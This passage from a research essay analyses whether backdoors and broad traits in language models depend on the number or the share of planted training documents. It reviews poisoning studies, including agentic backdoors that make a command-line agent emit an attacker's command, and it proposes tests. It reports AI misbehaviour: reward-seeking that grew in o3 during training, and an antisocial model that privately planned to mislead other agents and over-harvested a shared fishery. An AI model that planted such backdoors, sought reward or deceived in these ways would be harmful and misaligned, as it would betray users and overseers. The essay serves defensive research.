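They also found a sign that the other text used in training matters. They first followed the recipe of Slocum and colleagues, including the added web text and the opening marker. Their models could state the implanted belief when asked, but often didn't use it while working on a task. The researchers then dropped both the web text and the marker to make the belief more prominent. Because they removed both at once, it isn't clear which had kept the models from using the belief. If it was the web text, a model may need a higher concentration of documents to act on a belief than to hold it. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical Learnings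 from Synthetic Document Finetuning*, add that models used a belief more readily when the documents resembled the test tasks.

### Traits in ordinary models

None of this shows how ordinary models get their traits. Hu and colleagues point out that they made their facts artificially prominent by writing so many documents about them, all placed at the end of pretraining. In an ordinary corpus, text about Claude is scattered among billions of other documents, many of them contradictory.

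The o3 results are better evidence about where a trait comes from, because reward-seeking was already in the model before Højmark and colleagues added any documents. It increased during reinforcement learning, and they used the documents only to measure it. A small set of planted documents therefore can't explain the increase. The balance of the pretraining text can't explain it either, since both versions of o3 had the same pretraining, though pretraining may still have taught the model what a grader is. The evidence for the increase comes from a single training run, and the increase was clearer on some tasks than on others.

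Developers who want to instil good traits have also found that documents alone are unreliable. Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes training Gemini 3 Flash on documents about a Gemini with the traits they wanted. The first models could list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. After many weeks without success, the team got better results by starting from a pretrained model, planning each document in more detail and rewriting the drafts critically. The documents then improved behaviour on most of the safety tests, while example conversations improved it on all of them. If a few hundred documents could easily set a broad trait, a team trying to do so with carefully written text should have had less trouble.

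## The view that the findings limit the diffuse account without refuting it

In Souly and colleagues' pretraining runs, the 250 planted documents were a tiny share of the corpus but nearly all of the text that contained their trigger. On the intermediate view, a model's response to a prompt depends on the balance of the documents relevant to that kind of prompt, and very little on the rest of the corpus.

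Training pushes a model towards the frequencies in its text. If a trigger appears only in the planted documents, gibberish follows it 100% of the time, whether the corpus has 6 billion tokens or 260 billion. A fixed number of documents should therefore be enough at any corpus size, provided it can overcome the model's initial tendency to continue with ordinary text. Distrust is different because millions of ordinary pages bear on whom to trust. A larger corpus has more of these pages, so 250 planted documents would be a smaller share of the relevant text.

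This explains how gradient descent could apply the same arithmetic to every document and still require a fixed number of documents for backdoors but not for traits. Training on a page about contract law hardly weakens a learned tendency to produce gibberish after a rare trigger, whereas training on a story about an honest stranger does weaken learned distrust. Seddik and Seddik's theoretical results for small poisoned fractions rely on a comparable assumption, that the trigger is statistically unrelated to whatever separates the two classes, so the ordinary examples carry no information about it.

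### A toy model

A simple formula illustrates the argument. It isn't a law of how networks learn, and the numbers below are invented.

P = k / (k + m + a)

P is the probability that the model shows the planted behaviour, and k is the number of planted documents. m is the number of other documents that bear on the same prompts, all of which show the ordinary behaviour. a is the weight of the model's prior expectation, measured in documents. If a is 100, the prior counts as much as 100 documents showing the ordinary behaviour. Corpus size isn't in the formula, so it affects P only if it changes m.

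| Situation | k | m | a | P |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rare trigger, any corpus | 250 | 0 | 100 | 0.71 |
| Well-covered subject, small corpus | 250 | 1,000 | 100 | 0.19 |
| Well-covered subject, corpus 20 times as large | 250 | 20,000 | 100 | 0.01 |
| The same large corpus, more planted documents | 4,570 | 20,000 | 100 | 0.19 |

With a rare trigger, 250 documents have the same effect in every corpus. On a well-covered subject, their effect almost disappears as the corpus grows, and restoring it takes about 18 times as many documents. Under the same rule, the number of documents needed stays fixed for a rare trigger but grows nearly in proportion to the corpus for a well-covered subject.

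### Where the toy model goes wrong

For 100 documents and a rare trigger, the formula gives 0.5. If half of the triggered continuations had turned into gibberish, the average perplexity would surely have jumped, but the real attack failed with 100 documents. Changing the value of a doesn't help, because going from 100 documents to 250 raises P by at most a factor of 2.5, which is too little to turn a failure into a reliable backdoor.

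The Llama fine-tuning runs have the same problem. In the toy model, doubling k can at most double P. But the formula that Souly and colleagues fitted to those runs gives an attack success rate of about 3% with 5 poisoned examples, 19% with 10 and 61% with 20, all out of 1,000 examples in total. Learning starts slowly and then speeds up, so a realistic version of the toy model would need something like a threshold. However, their fit to the Pythia pretraining runs has no term for dataset size, as the intermediate view predicts when m is zero.

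The toy model also leaves out the order of training. When the poisoned examples came first, training on 100,000 harmless examples afterwards almost erased the backdoor, although none of them contained the trigger. A defender of the view has to concede that unrelated text can make a model forget, but can still claim that such text makes little difference as long as planted documents keep appearing alongside it.

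The fine-tuning runs with mixed data fit this claim but don't test the view's key prediction, because only the number of unrelated examples increased. If the refusals had counted as competing text, P could never have exceeded one half, yet one model complied with 96% of the triggered requests. No run included competing text, which would have to contain the trigger.

### Text that directly competes

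Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on text that made conflicting claims about 52 well-known facts. Some of the text gave the true version and some a plausible false one, such as that the tiger is the fastest animal. When 10% of the text was false, the models gave the false answer 5% to 9% of the time. This rose to between 27% and 33% when half the text was false, and to between 55% and about 64% when 90% or all of it was.

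The toy model can reproduce these figures surprisingly well. If a is 0.6 times the number of training documents, P is 6% when 10% of the documents are false, 31% when half are and 63% when all are. But this value of a was chosen to fit the figures, and the formula leaves out the 25% to 35% of answers that typically matched neither version. Churina and colleagues also saw beliefs change abruptly after long stretches of stability, rather than gradually with each document. And because every run had the same length, the number of false documents rose with their share, so the experiment shows that at least one of them matters but doesn't separate their effects.

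*Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) reports evidence for the same conclusion from four models fine-tuned on pairs of conflicting facts. GPT-2 XL gave the two answers average probabilities of 0.43 and 0.41, and the other models split theirs just as evenly. The formula would suggest this result for equal amounts of text supporting each answer.

However, documents don't always count equally. In the experiments in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026), each problem occurred exactly twice, once with the right answer and once with a wrong one. A model that matched frequencies would prefer the right answer half the time. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters preferred it 59% of the time, while models with 3.5 million to 26 million did no better than chance. Correct answers follow a common rule and random errors don't, so each correct document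 can support the others in a way that counting documents for and against doesn't capture.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing the key prediction. They planted short exchanges that favoured one of two rivals, such as Boeing over Airbus, without any trigger. They pretrained models of five sizes on about 40 tokens per parameter, then measured how often each model preferred the favoured rival's name in 20 new exchanges. Ordinary web text about aircraft makers presumably makes up a similar share of each corpus, so a corpus ten times as large should contain about ten times as much of it.

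Their results allow a comparison that they didn't set out to make. Multiplying each planted share by the size of the corpus gives the number of planted tokens, and some small and large models turn out to have received nearly the same number:

| Model | Planted share | Planted tokens | Rise in preference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 65 million | 0.01% | 0.26 million | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 0.28 million | 11.1 points |
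| 150 million | 0.01% | 0.60 million | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 0.52 million | 11.2 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

In each pair, the planted exchanges made up a tenth as large a share of the larger model's training data, which contained about ten times as much other text. If web text about the companies competed with the planted exchanges, the effect should have been much weaker in the larger model. It was about a third weaker in the middle pair and hardly changed in the others. This is evidence against the intermediate view, and it comes from opinions on familiar subjects, where shares should matter if that view is right.

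This evidence isn't decisive, because the larger models may have made up for the dilution by learning more from each document. The planted text also consisted of only 40 exchanges, and training must have repeated each one roughly a thousand times for the models in the last pair. The test also used the same format as the planted text. Few web pages pose a question about Boeing and Airbus and answer it in three sentences, so there may have been little competing text of that kind. It is hard to say whether a defender of the diffuse account is entitled to that last reply.

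### Rare facts and mixing thresholds

Researchers have long studied how the amount of relevant text affects the facts models learn. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned the same people, places or things as the question and its answer. Models of up to 176 billion parameters answered more accurately when the corpus contained more relevant documents, and the researchers found evidence that the relationship was causal. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few relevant documents. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) likewise found that the logarithm of a fact's frequency strongly predicts recall in an OLMo model, starting early in training.

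These findings fit the view in one respect. Most rare facts have hardly any competing text, so the toy model predicts that accuracy rises with k. But within a single corpus, a larger count is also a larger share, so the correlation can't show whether count or share is responsible for the higher accuracy.

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, did separate them. They wrote biographies of invented people, with five facts each, such as a birth date and an employer, and mixed them with web text. They trained a model with 70 million parameters on 32 billion tokens, with the biographies of 320,000 people making up 10% to 45% of the mix. The model recalled almost nothing when the biographies' share was 25% or less, and its accuracy began to climb steadily above 30%.

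They then tested whether longer training would make up for a low share. They kept the share at 20% and trained the small model on 512 billion tokens, which included each biography about 3,000 times. Accuracy was still near zero. Here a large fixed number of exposures was not enough, and the outcome depended on the share.

This is a difficulty for opponents of the diffuse account, but also for the intermediate view. The web text contained nothing about the invented people, so m was zero, and 3,000 readings should have been plenty. Gu and colleagues attribute the threshold to limited capacity. They compare a model to someone packing a knapsack, who takes the items worth most for the space they need. Storing a fact lowers the average loss in proportion to how often the fact comes up. If it comes up too rarely, the model lowers its loss more by using the same capacity for web text. Consistent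 with this, discarding half of a larger set of biographies made each remaining one come up more often and raised the accuracy of a 410-million-parameter model from near zero to 37%.

Unrelated text can therefore compete for the network's capacity even when it doesn't affect responses to the same prompts. A defender can reply that 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million facts, far more than a very small model can store alongside web text, while a backdoor is a single rule. This reply is plausible for backdoors, but nobody knows how much capacity a disposition such as distrust takes up.

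The capacity theory even offers a rival explanation of the near-constant number. It predicts that the frequency a fact needs falls with model size M according to a power law:

f ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

In the biography experiments, the measured exponent α + 1 was about 1.15. Chinchilla-optimal training uses about 22 times as much text for a model with 13 billion parameters as for one with 600 million. If the same rule applied to backdoors, the frequency needed would be about 35 times lower for the larger model, so the number of documents needed would fall by a little over a third. A rule about shares of the corpus could thus produce a nearly fixed number of documents, because larger models need smaller shares.

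Capacity does not explain the runs where Souly and colleagues changed only the corpus and the number of documents needed to install the backdoor stayed about the same. For a fixed model, the lack of competing text is a better explanation of the backdoor results.

### Clean text that strengthens a backdoor

On the intermediate view, clean text either competes with a backdoor or has no effect on it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean text can also make a backdoor possible.

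The researchers told one copy of the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular name. They kept only its number lists, so no German word was left, and fine-tuned another copy on 5,000 of them. Earlier research had shown that a trait can pass between copies of a model through such data, but here the second copy never answered in German. They then added 100,000 number lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. Now the second copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt contained the name, and never when it didn't.

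Training on the 5,000 lists alone for the same number of steps had no effect, so longer training can't explain the result. The added text also had to resemble the planted text. When general instructions and answers replaced the clean number lists, the rate of German answers was 0%.

If the clean lists count as competing text in the toy model because they involve the same task, they should have weakened the backdoor. If only text with the trigger, the user's name, counts, m stays at zero and the lists should have had no effect. In this experiment they strengthened the backdoor, so both predictions were wrong, though predicting no effect was not wrong about the direction.

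Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model. In the planted examples, the task and the name always occur together, so the network can attribute the German to either. It attributes it to the task, which is the more prominent feature, and then shows nothing in ordinary conversation, where nobody asks for number lists. Clean examples of the task without German rule out this solution and leave the name as the explanation. With the letters changed to fit the toy model, their formula for the strength of the backdoor is

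L = 1 / (1 + c/k + c/(b + qn))

Here k is the number of planted examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q measures how similar the two sets are, from 0 for unrelated text to 1 for the same task. The network's resistance to linking the German to the task is b, and its much greater resistance to linking the German to the name is c. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 for b and 1,500 for c, 5,000 planted examples give 0.03 on their own and 0.76 when 100,000 clean examples of the same task are added. Adding unrelated text instead leaves the result at 0.03.

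As the amount of matching text grows without limit, the formula approaches k/(k + c), which is the toy model with no competing documents and a prior weight of c. The toy model can therefore be read as a special case where the corpus has plenty of text like the planted documents but without the trigger. Pretraining on web text fits this case well, because each planted gibberish document began as an ordinary one. A larger corpus might then even strengthen a backdoor slightly.

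This reading has limits. The language-model experiments were all fine-tuning runs on small models. When planted examples were so rare that the average batch had fewer than one, more clean data weakened the backdoor again. The planted documents in large pretraining corpora are far rarer than that. The regression model also can't explain why another small model learned the German habit from 50,000 planted examples without any clean ones.

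### Can "relevant" absorb any result?

Critics can fairly complain that defenders of this view can explain away every one of these findings. If the number of documents needed stays fixed as other text is added, defenders can say that the added text was irrelevant, and if the number rises, they can say that the text was relevant. The language-switching backdoor shows how tempting this is. It survived nearly 100,000 English answers to English questions but did not survive about 100 English answers to German questions, and a defender would call only the second set relevant. Defenders can also always explain Graf and colleagues' results by saying that the web pages about Boeing were in the wrong format.

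The complaint is justified when someone decides which documents are relevant after seeing the result, but the view doesn't require that. The 2022 study of rare facts counted relevant documents with a mechanical rule that didn't depend on how the model performed. For behaviours that have no names to search for, researchers could use the similarity term in Ren's analysis. Before the main experiment, they would take one training step on a candidate document and measure how much that step changes the model's answers to the test prompts. Documents that change the answers by more than a threshold published in advance would count as relevant.

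Similarity changes during training, so a document might qualify under this measure early and not later. A single step would also miss what Clarke and colleagues found, which depends on the contrast between two sets of documents. Still, a rule that is sometimes wrong is much better than a word that fits every outcome. For the language switch, the rule would have to classify the English and German questions before anyone fine-tuned on them. A fair test would also need both kinds of question to be added in the same way, since the English ones were mixed in with the poisoning and the German ones came after it.

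The diffuse account also needs amending where it has already failed. Its defenders should accept a minimum number of documents, the effects of training order and the limits of capacity as parts of the theory. Otherwise they could bring in any of these whenever a prediction fails.

### Predictions that could fail

The most direct test uses a common phrase as the trigger. If a phrase occurs in one ordinary document in a million, about 104 documents in the smaller Olmo 3 pretraining mix would contain it, and about 3,870 in the full mix. With a set to 100, the toy model predicts that even odds would require 204 planted documents in the smaller corpus and 3,970 in the larger one, compared with 100 in both for a trigger that occurs nowhere else. The exact numbers matter little, but the common phrase should need many more documents in the larger corpus. If it doesn't, competing text doesn't explain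 why some effects depend on a fixed number of documents and others on a share of the corpus.

The comparison has to be between corpora, not triggers, because triggers differ in other ways. At the same dose, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* reports far more success with a family of ordinary-looking file paths than with a string that doesn't occur in normal text. This shows that rarity alone doesn't make a trigger easy to learn. It doesn't refute the view, because such paths may themselves be scarce on the web and the two triggers reached the model in different ways. In a set of fine-tuned models, *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) found that a trigger's length seemed to matter more than its rarity for confining the behaviour to prompts containing the trigger.

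Researchers could run other tests with the methods they already have:

| Test | Prediction of the intermediate view | Result that would count against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep 100 poisoned fine-tuning examples and add refusals that contain the trigger | The attack success rate falls as these refusals multiply | It stays the same when they far outnumber the poisoned examples |
| Keep the documents recommending 450°F and add either pages recommending 350°F or random pages | Belief falls much more with the pages about baking | Both additions have about the same effect |
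| Plant the same number of favourable exchanges about Boeing and about an invented aircraft maker, then enlarge the corpus | The effect shrinks for Boeing and holds for the invented company | The effect holds equally well for both |
| Plant 250 documents that express distrust, without a trigger, in a small and a large corpus | Any shift across unrelated prompts shrinks in the large corpus | The same broad shift appears in both |

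The test with distrust bears most directly on the diffuse account and is also the easiest to get wrong. If the 250 documents had no effect in either corpus, the result would fit the view but wouldn't test it, so the researchers would first have to find how many documents it takes to produce an effect in the small corpus. They would also have to use models of the same size for both corpora.

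## Whether the number stays fixed for harder behaviours that must survive later training

Writing gibberish after a trigger is probably one of the easiest behaviours to plant. Souly and colleagues measured it before any post-training and left open whether it would survive that stage. Anthropic noted in its announcement that earlier researchers had found it harder to backdoor code or get around safety guardrails than to plant gibberish.

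The attacks by Zhang and colleagues already differed in this way at the same dose. After post-training, the gibberish attack still worked on up to 100% of triggered prompts, but the attack meant to make the assistant comply with harmful requests failed. Its trigger often made answers incoherent, but it didn't make them consistently less safe than a clean model's. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have had too little pretraining to learn coherent answers to such requests. Competing text doesn't obviously explain the difference, because post-training included both safe answers to harmful requests and sensible answers to ordinary ones, presumably all without the trigger.

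### A planted command

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests a harder behaviour with much more extensive post-training. The researchers pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, based on the open Qwen3 design, on 100 billion tokens of web text each. Planted documents made up 0.1% of that text. The researchers then used only clean data to train the models as command-line agents, which respond to a request by writing commands for a computer to execute. This training included more than 140,000 example conversations, 9,369 preference pairs and reinforcement learning on 200 tasks.

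The planted behaviour was to output a command that would let an attacker run programs on the user's machine. One trigger was a string that doesn't occur in ordinary text, and the other was the family of ordinary-looking file paths. Some planted documents were invented conversations in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. Others stated in ordinary prose, such as a forum answer or a changelog, that the trigger calls for the command.

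To measure success, the researchers drew 32 responses to each of about 1,000 prompts. A prompt counted as a success if at least one response contained the command, because a deployed agent would meet the trigger many times and the attacker would need it to work only once. If every response had the same independent chance p of containing the command, the success rate would be

1 − (1 − p)^32

which is already 48% when p is 2%. A weak backdoor can therefore score fairly well. The table gives the percentage of successful prompts after all post-training, averaged over three training runs:

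| Trigger | Planted documents | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File paths | State the rule | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| File paths | Demonstrate it | 0.0% | 0.3% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | State the rule | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | Demonstrate it | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

For the largest model and documents that state the rule, the command appeared in 50.9% of individual responses with the file paths and 1.8% with the rare string. If the 1.8% were spread evenly over all prompts, about 44% of prompts would have succeeded, but only 10.5% did. So the rare string worked repeatedly on a few prompts and not at all on most.

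Success rose with model size, although every model received the same number of planted documents and the same amount of other text. The researchers suspect that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. But results varied widely between runs. With the file paths and stated rules, success ranged from 0.5% to 30.6% in the smallest model and from 24.4% to 83.5% in the middle one. Only the largest model's range, 87.9% to 96.7%, did not overlap with another.

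"Survival" is a slightly misleading word for what happened during post-training, because the measured success rate rose. With the file paths and stated rules, the largest model's success rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The base model hadn't yet learned the chat format of the test, so the 30.2% probably understates what it had learned from the planted documents. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* found that clean reinforcement learning can strengthen a dormant backdoor if the planted behaviour happens to earn more reward, although this didn't happen when the initial poisoning was too weak.

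### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

The researchers explain the large gap between the two kinds of document by arguing that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, whereas stated rules teach a belief. Clean post-training consists largely of conversations, so it can overwrite a pattern learned from conversations. But it contains nothing to correct a supposed fact that the model learned from prose, and the model can act on that fact in a chat format even though none of the planted documents used one. The idea comes from synthetic document fine-tuning.

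They offer this as one possible explanation, but their experiments don't test it directly. They measured general ability and attack success, but didn't check whether a model would affirm the rule when asked or defend it when challenged, as Slocum and colleagues did in their belief tests.

Documents that state the rule also contain the exact command, so a simpler explanation is possible. The model only has to learn that one string follows another in many kinds of text. It doesn't have to turn a description into an action, as GPT-3 had to when it read in English that Pangolin answers in German. The researchers acknowledge that their attack plants a fixed string. They leave open whether behaviours that can't be reduced to a fixed string, such as inserting a different subtle flaw into each program an agent edits, would last as well.

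The two sets of documents also differed in number. The researchers generated both from 20 technical fields with 500 topics each, but used 50 writing styles for the documents that state the rule and 20 for those that demonstrate it. At one document per combination, that makes 500,000 of the first kind and 200,000 of the second. Since each set made up 0.1% of the corpus, the demonstrations must have been about two and a half times as long on average.

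This difference is unlikely to explain the gap. In a separate run with a smaller corpus, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned from only 50,000 documents stating the rule, and the rare string succeeded on 20.8% of prompts. Models of the same size given four times as many demonstrations scored 0.0% in all three runs.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report contrary evidence from a different setting in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They trained models on documents about a fictional charter for assigning crews to trading voyages, then fine-tuned the models on examples that covered five of the charter's seven clauses. The documents raised compliance with the other two clauses from 19% to 53% in a model with about 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in one with 27 billion. The improvement shrank in both models when the researchers replaced the documents that demonstrated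 those two clauses with the same amount of description.

The results may be compatible. Baines and colleagues put their demonstrations in prose documents instead of chat transcripts, so the chat format may explain why demonstrations did poorly in the agent experiment. Their charter also requires the model to compare crews on several attributes, such as how recently each one last worked. Describing such a clause doesn't give the model the right answer for a new list of crews, whereas the planted rule gives it the whole command. Stating a rule may therefore work best when the rule includes the exact output.

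Baines and colleagues also tested how well a planted motivation survives later training that contradicts it. After training the largest model on 190 million tokens of charter documents, they fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. In another run, they changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favour profit over the charter, and the figure fell to 13%. Yet in ordinary conversation the two versions discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often.

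This result means the belief hypothesis gives an attacker less assurance, because a model can keep what it learned from documents but stop acting on it. The agents' post-training was clean, but it presumably contained no examples that paired either trigger with a harmless response. Their backdoor survived long training on other things, which is weaker evidence of durability than surviving even a few contradicting examples.

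### Half a million documents

The planted text was 0.1% of 100 billion tokens, or about 100 million tokens, so the 500,000 documents that stated the rule averaged about 200 tokens each. They were 2,000 times as numerous as the 250 documents that planted the gibberish backdoor and contained about 240 times as much text.

The agent experiment was designed to show that the attack is possible, not to find the fewest documents it needs. But the researchers also trained the largest model on fewer documents, using the rare string and stated rules. After post-training, the attack succeeded 20.0% of the time with the full set, 0.8% with 50,000 documents and 1.4% with 2,500. They trained one model for each document count, and they attribute the higher rate with 2,500 documents than with 50,000 to chance.

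With the trigger, 1.4% of prompts produced the command at least once in 32 tries. The model never produced it on the same tasks without the trigger, so it had apparently learned something from the 2,500 documents. The attack was still very weak, since only 0.07% of individual responses contained the command.

The smaller dose of 2,500 short documents contained about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the 250 gibberish documents. The result was far weaker than in the gibberish experiments, even though spreading the text over ten times as many documents should have helped if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, success depends on the number of training steps that include planted text.

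Post-training might account for this, so a better comparison is the gibberish attack of Zhang and colleagues, which used a million planted tokens and still had a clear effect after post-training. The run with 50,000 documents used ten times as much text about the command, but the command appeared on only 0.8% of prompts, even with 32 tries at each. The models, the documents and the post-training all differed, but a gap this large suggests that the behaviour matters too.

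The agent attack failed completely in all five runs that used 250 documents. These documents contained about 50,000 tokens in total, an eighth as many as the gibberish text, so the failures don't show that 250 longer documents would also fail.

Together, these results make it very unlikely that 250 documents are enough for every behaviour an attacker might choose. They don't refute the more modest claim that each behaviour requires its own number of documents, which stays the same as the corpus grows. For the planted command, that number could be fixed even if it is in the tens or hundreds of thousands.

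### Count or share for the planted command

Another set of runs trained each model on a corpus suited to its size, with 15 billion, 40 billion or 100 billion tokens. These runs are the closest the experiment comes to separating the effect of the number of documents from that of their share of the corpus. The table combines them with the dose series for the largest model. All the runs in the table used documents that state the rule, and a dash marks a combination that doesn't appear among the runs.

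| Model | Corpus | Documents | Share of tokens | Rare string | File paths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 250 | 0.0003% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 2,500 | 0.003% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | – |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 250 | 0.0001% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.001% | – | 0.0% |
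| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | – |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | – | 0.0% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | – |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | – |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | – |

Neither the number of documents nor their share of the corpus predicts these results well. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, success was 0.6% for the smallest model, 20.8% for the middle one and 0.8% for the largest. If the number of documents decided the outcome, the three rates should be similar. If their share did, the rates should fall steadily as models get larger, because the documents' share of the largest corpus was a seventh of their share of the smallest. If larger models simply learned more from the same documents, the rates should rise steadily.

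The middle model's result is also odd compared with the main experiment, where three models of the same size trained on 500,000 such documents at four times the planted share. Their success with the rare string averaged 4.0%, and the best run reached only 9.4%. The middle model did more than twice as well as that run with a tenth of the documents. The shorter corpus may have helped, perhaps because the model had less time to forget, or this may just have been a lucky run.

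Chance could well explain part of the apparent effect of dose. Three runs of the largest model used the full set of documents and the rare string and differed only in their random seed, but their success rates ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The dose series starts from the most successful of these runs and shows a 25-fold decline, to 0.8%. If it had started from the least successful, the decline would have been about fivefold. Both low-dose results are below all three full-dose results, so a larger dose probably did help, but by an uncertain amount.

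The researchers also tested the low-dose models with the rare string at a random position in the request, instead of in a block of text after it. Success was again lower with more documents, at 0.4% with 50,000 and 1.7% with 2,500. This rules out some noise from the choice of prompt format, but not differences between training runs, because the models were the same.

The experiment therefore leaves open whether the number of documents or their share of the training data matters for the planted command. A proper test would need a single model size, several runs per condition because results vary between seeds, and a dose high enough to produce more than a handful of successes.

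### Does the ordinary-looking trigger count against rarity?

The intermediate view holds that a rare trigger needs few documents because little other text competes with them. The file paths were much more successful, which looks like evidence against this view.

But the researchers tested the two triggers on different kinds of request. They attached the rare string to unrelated tasks, such as listing recently changed files, and excluded tasks that asked the agent to download or install anything. The file paths appeared in requests to set up a system, where running a script from elsewhere is natural, so the planted command was much closer to what the agent might have done anyway. Clean models never produced the planted command in either case, but they couldn't have known the attacker's address, so this doesn't make the tests equivalent.

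Text classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can insert different trigger words into the same texts. Li, Mekala and colleagues (2021), in *BFClass*, trained BERT, an older language model, to label film reviews as positive or negative. They planted reviews that contained a trigger word and carried the label "positive", and looked for the smallest planted share that made the trigger work at least 90% of the time. That share rose almost linearly with how common the word was. As a lower bound, they fitted

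E ≥ 0.092ρ + 0.15

where E is the planted percentage of all reviews and ρ is the percentage of reviews that contain the word. In their set of 42,500 reviews, a word that occurs almost nowhere would need at least 64 planted reviews. A word that occurs in 10% of reviews would need at least 455.

The intermediate view predicts this direction, although under the toy model the common word would require thousands of planted reviews. Each planted review evidently had much more influence than an ordinary review containing the same word. *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports a similar pattern among four words of related meaning. With 5% of the data poisoned each time, the attack worked better the rarer the word was. These experiments used classifiers with only a few possible outputs and varied the trigger, not the dataset size, so they support the role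 of rarity but don't show that the number stays fixed as a corpus grows.

The success of the file paths therefore suggests that a planted behaviour takes hold more easily where it already fits the request. It is only weak evidence against rarity as an explanation of why small numbers of documents can work, because the high success rates came from 500,000 documents. In all five runs with 2,500 or fewer, success after post-training was 0.0%.

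## Whether small doses of text shift broad traits

Researchers can test for a planted command using only its trigger, but they need many unrelated tasks to test for a broad trait such as distrust. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) ran such tests on models trained on varying amounts of text about the motives of people who use AI assistants.

### What a model learns about its users

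Kumar and colleagues compiled 1,625 everyday uses of AI assistants from usage reports by OpenAI and Anthropic. A language model wrote news articles, policy briefs, forum threads and other documents about these uses, each in four versions. The versions share a task and a setting but give most users a different motive. In a prosocial document, researchers use an assistant to review the literature so that the public can benefit from the findings. In the antisocial version, they use it to leave out contrary evidence and mislead funders. In another version, people honestly advance their own careers, and in the last they simply want the task done. Each version has its own set of 12,358 training documents, or about 14.5 million tokens. Kumar and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of Qwen3-32B on each set, with about three passes through the data.

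The models adopted the beliefs. Those trained on the antisocial set endorsed its claims about users 97.8% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. They also described the world in general as less good and less safe on a psychological questionnaire.

In a trust game, the model decides how much of $10 to send to another player, who receives triple that amount and may return some of it. After seeing a record of ten exchanges in which a person had returned very little, prosocial models sent $4.30 on average, but antisocial models sent $0.08. The antisocial models sent $7.19 when a random device with the same record determined the return, so their low transfers to a person evidently reflected distrust of people rather than an aversion to losing money.

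Antisocial models also attributed negative intent to 78% of harmless requests, while none of the other models did so for more than 2%. Despite this wariness, the antisocial models gave more help with malicious requests than the original model did.

In a simulated fishery, five agents share a lake with 100 tons of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles, up to 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons a month, the fish never run out. When all five agents were based on the original model, the fish lasted the full twelve months. When an antisocial model replaced one of them, the fish ran out early in all 15 runs, after 3.7 months on average. The antisocial agent caught an average of 23.3 tons in the first month, and in every run its private notes from that month included a plan to mislead the others. With a prosocial replacement, the fish lasted all twelve months in 14 of 15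 runs.

These effects are broad enough to count as a change in traits, since they appear in several unrelated tasks without a trigger. They depend on what the documents say about people. Kumar and colleagues trained another copy of the model on Tice and colleagues' documents about misaligned AI, and it endorsed the antisocial claims only 7.8% of the time.

Money sent to strangers is a less reliable sign of distrust. Without any record of the other player's behaviour, prosocial models sent about $5.50, antisocial models about $4.10, and the original model only $3.50, so training on text about exploitative users had increased the amount. A copy trained on stories of bad luck, in which nobody was at fault, sent just $2.50, although it hadn't acquired the antisocial beliefs. This matters because the dose test measured behaviour by the money sent to strangers.

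### One per cent of the tokens

For the dose test, Kumar and colleagues mixed antisocial documents into ordinary web text. They trained three models at each dose, each for 42.6 million tokens, or about three passes through the mixture. The document counts for the three mixtures in the table are estimates based on the average document length.

| Share of tokens | Different antisocial documents | Antisocial documents read, with repeats |
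| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | about 12 | about 36 |
| 1% | about 120 | about 360 |
| 10% | about 1,200 | about 3,600 |
| 100% | 12,358 | about 36,000 |

At 1%, the models endorsed the antisocial claims 64.4% of the time, compared with 13.3% after web text alone. About a hundredth of the documents produced 60% of the full set's increase. That share is exaggerated because endorsement can't exceed 100%, but in log-odds, which have no upper limit, the small dose still produced more than 40% of the full effect. Endorsement generally rose with the dose, although the models trained at 10% differed more from one another.

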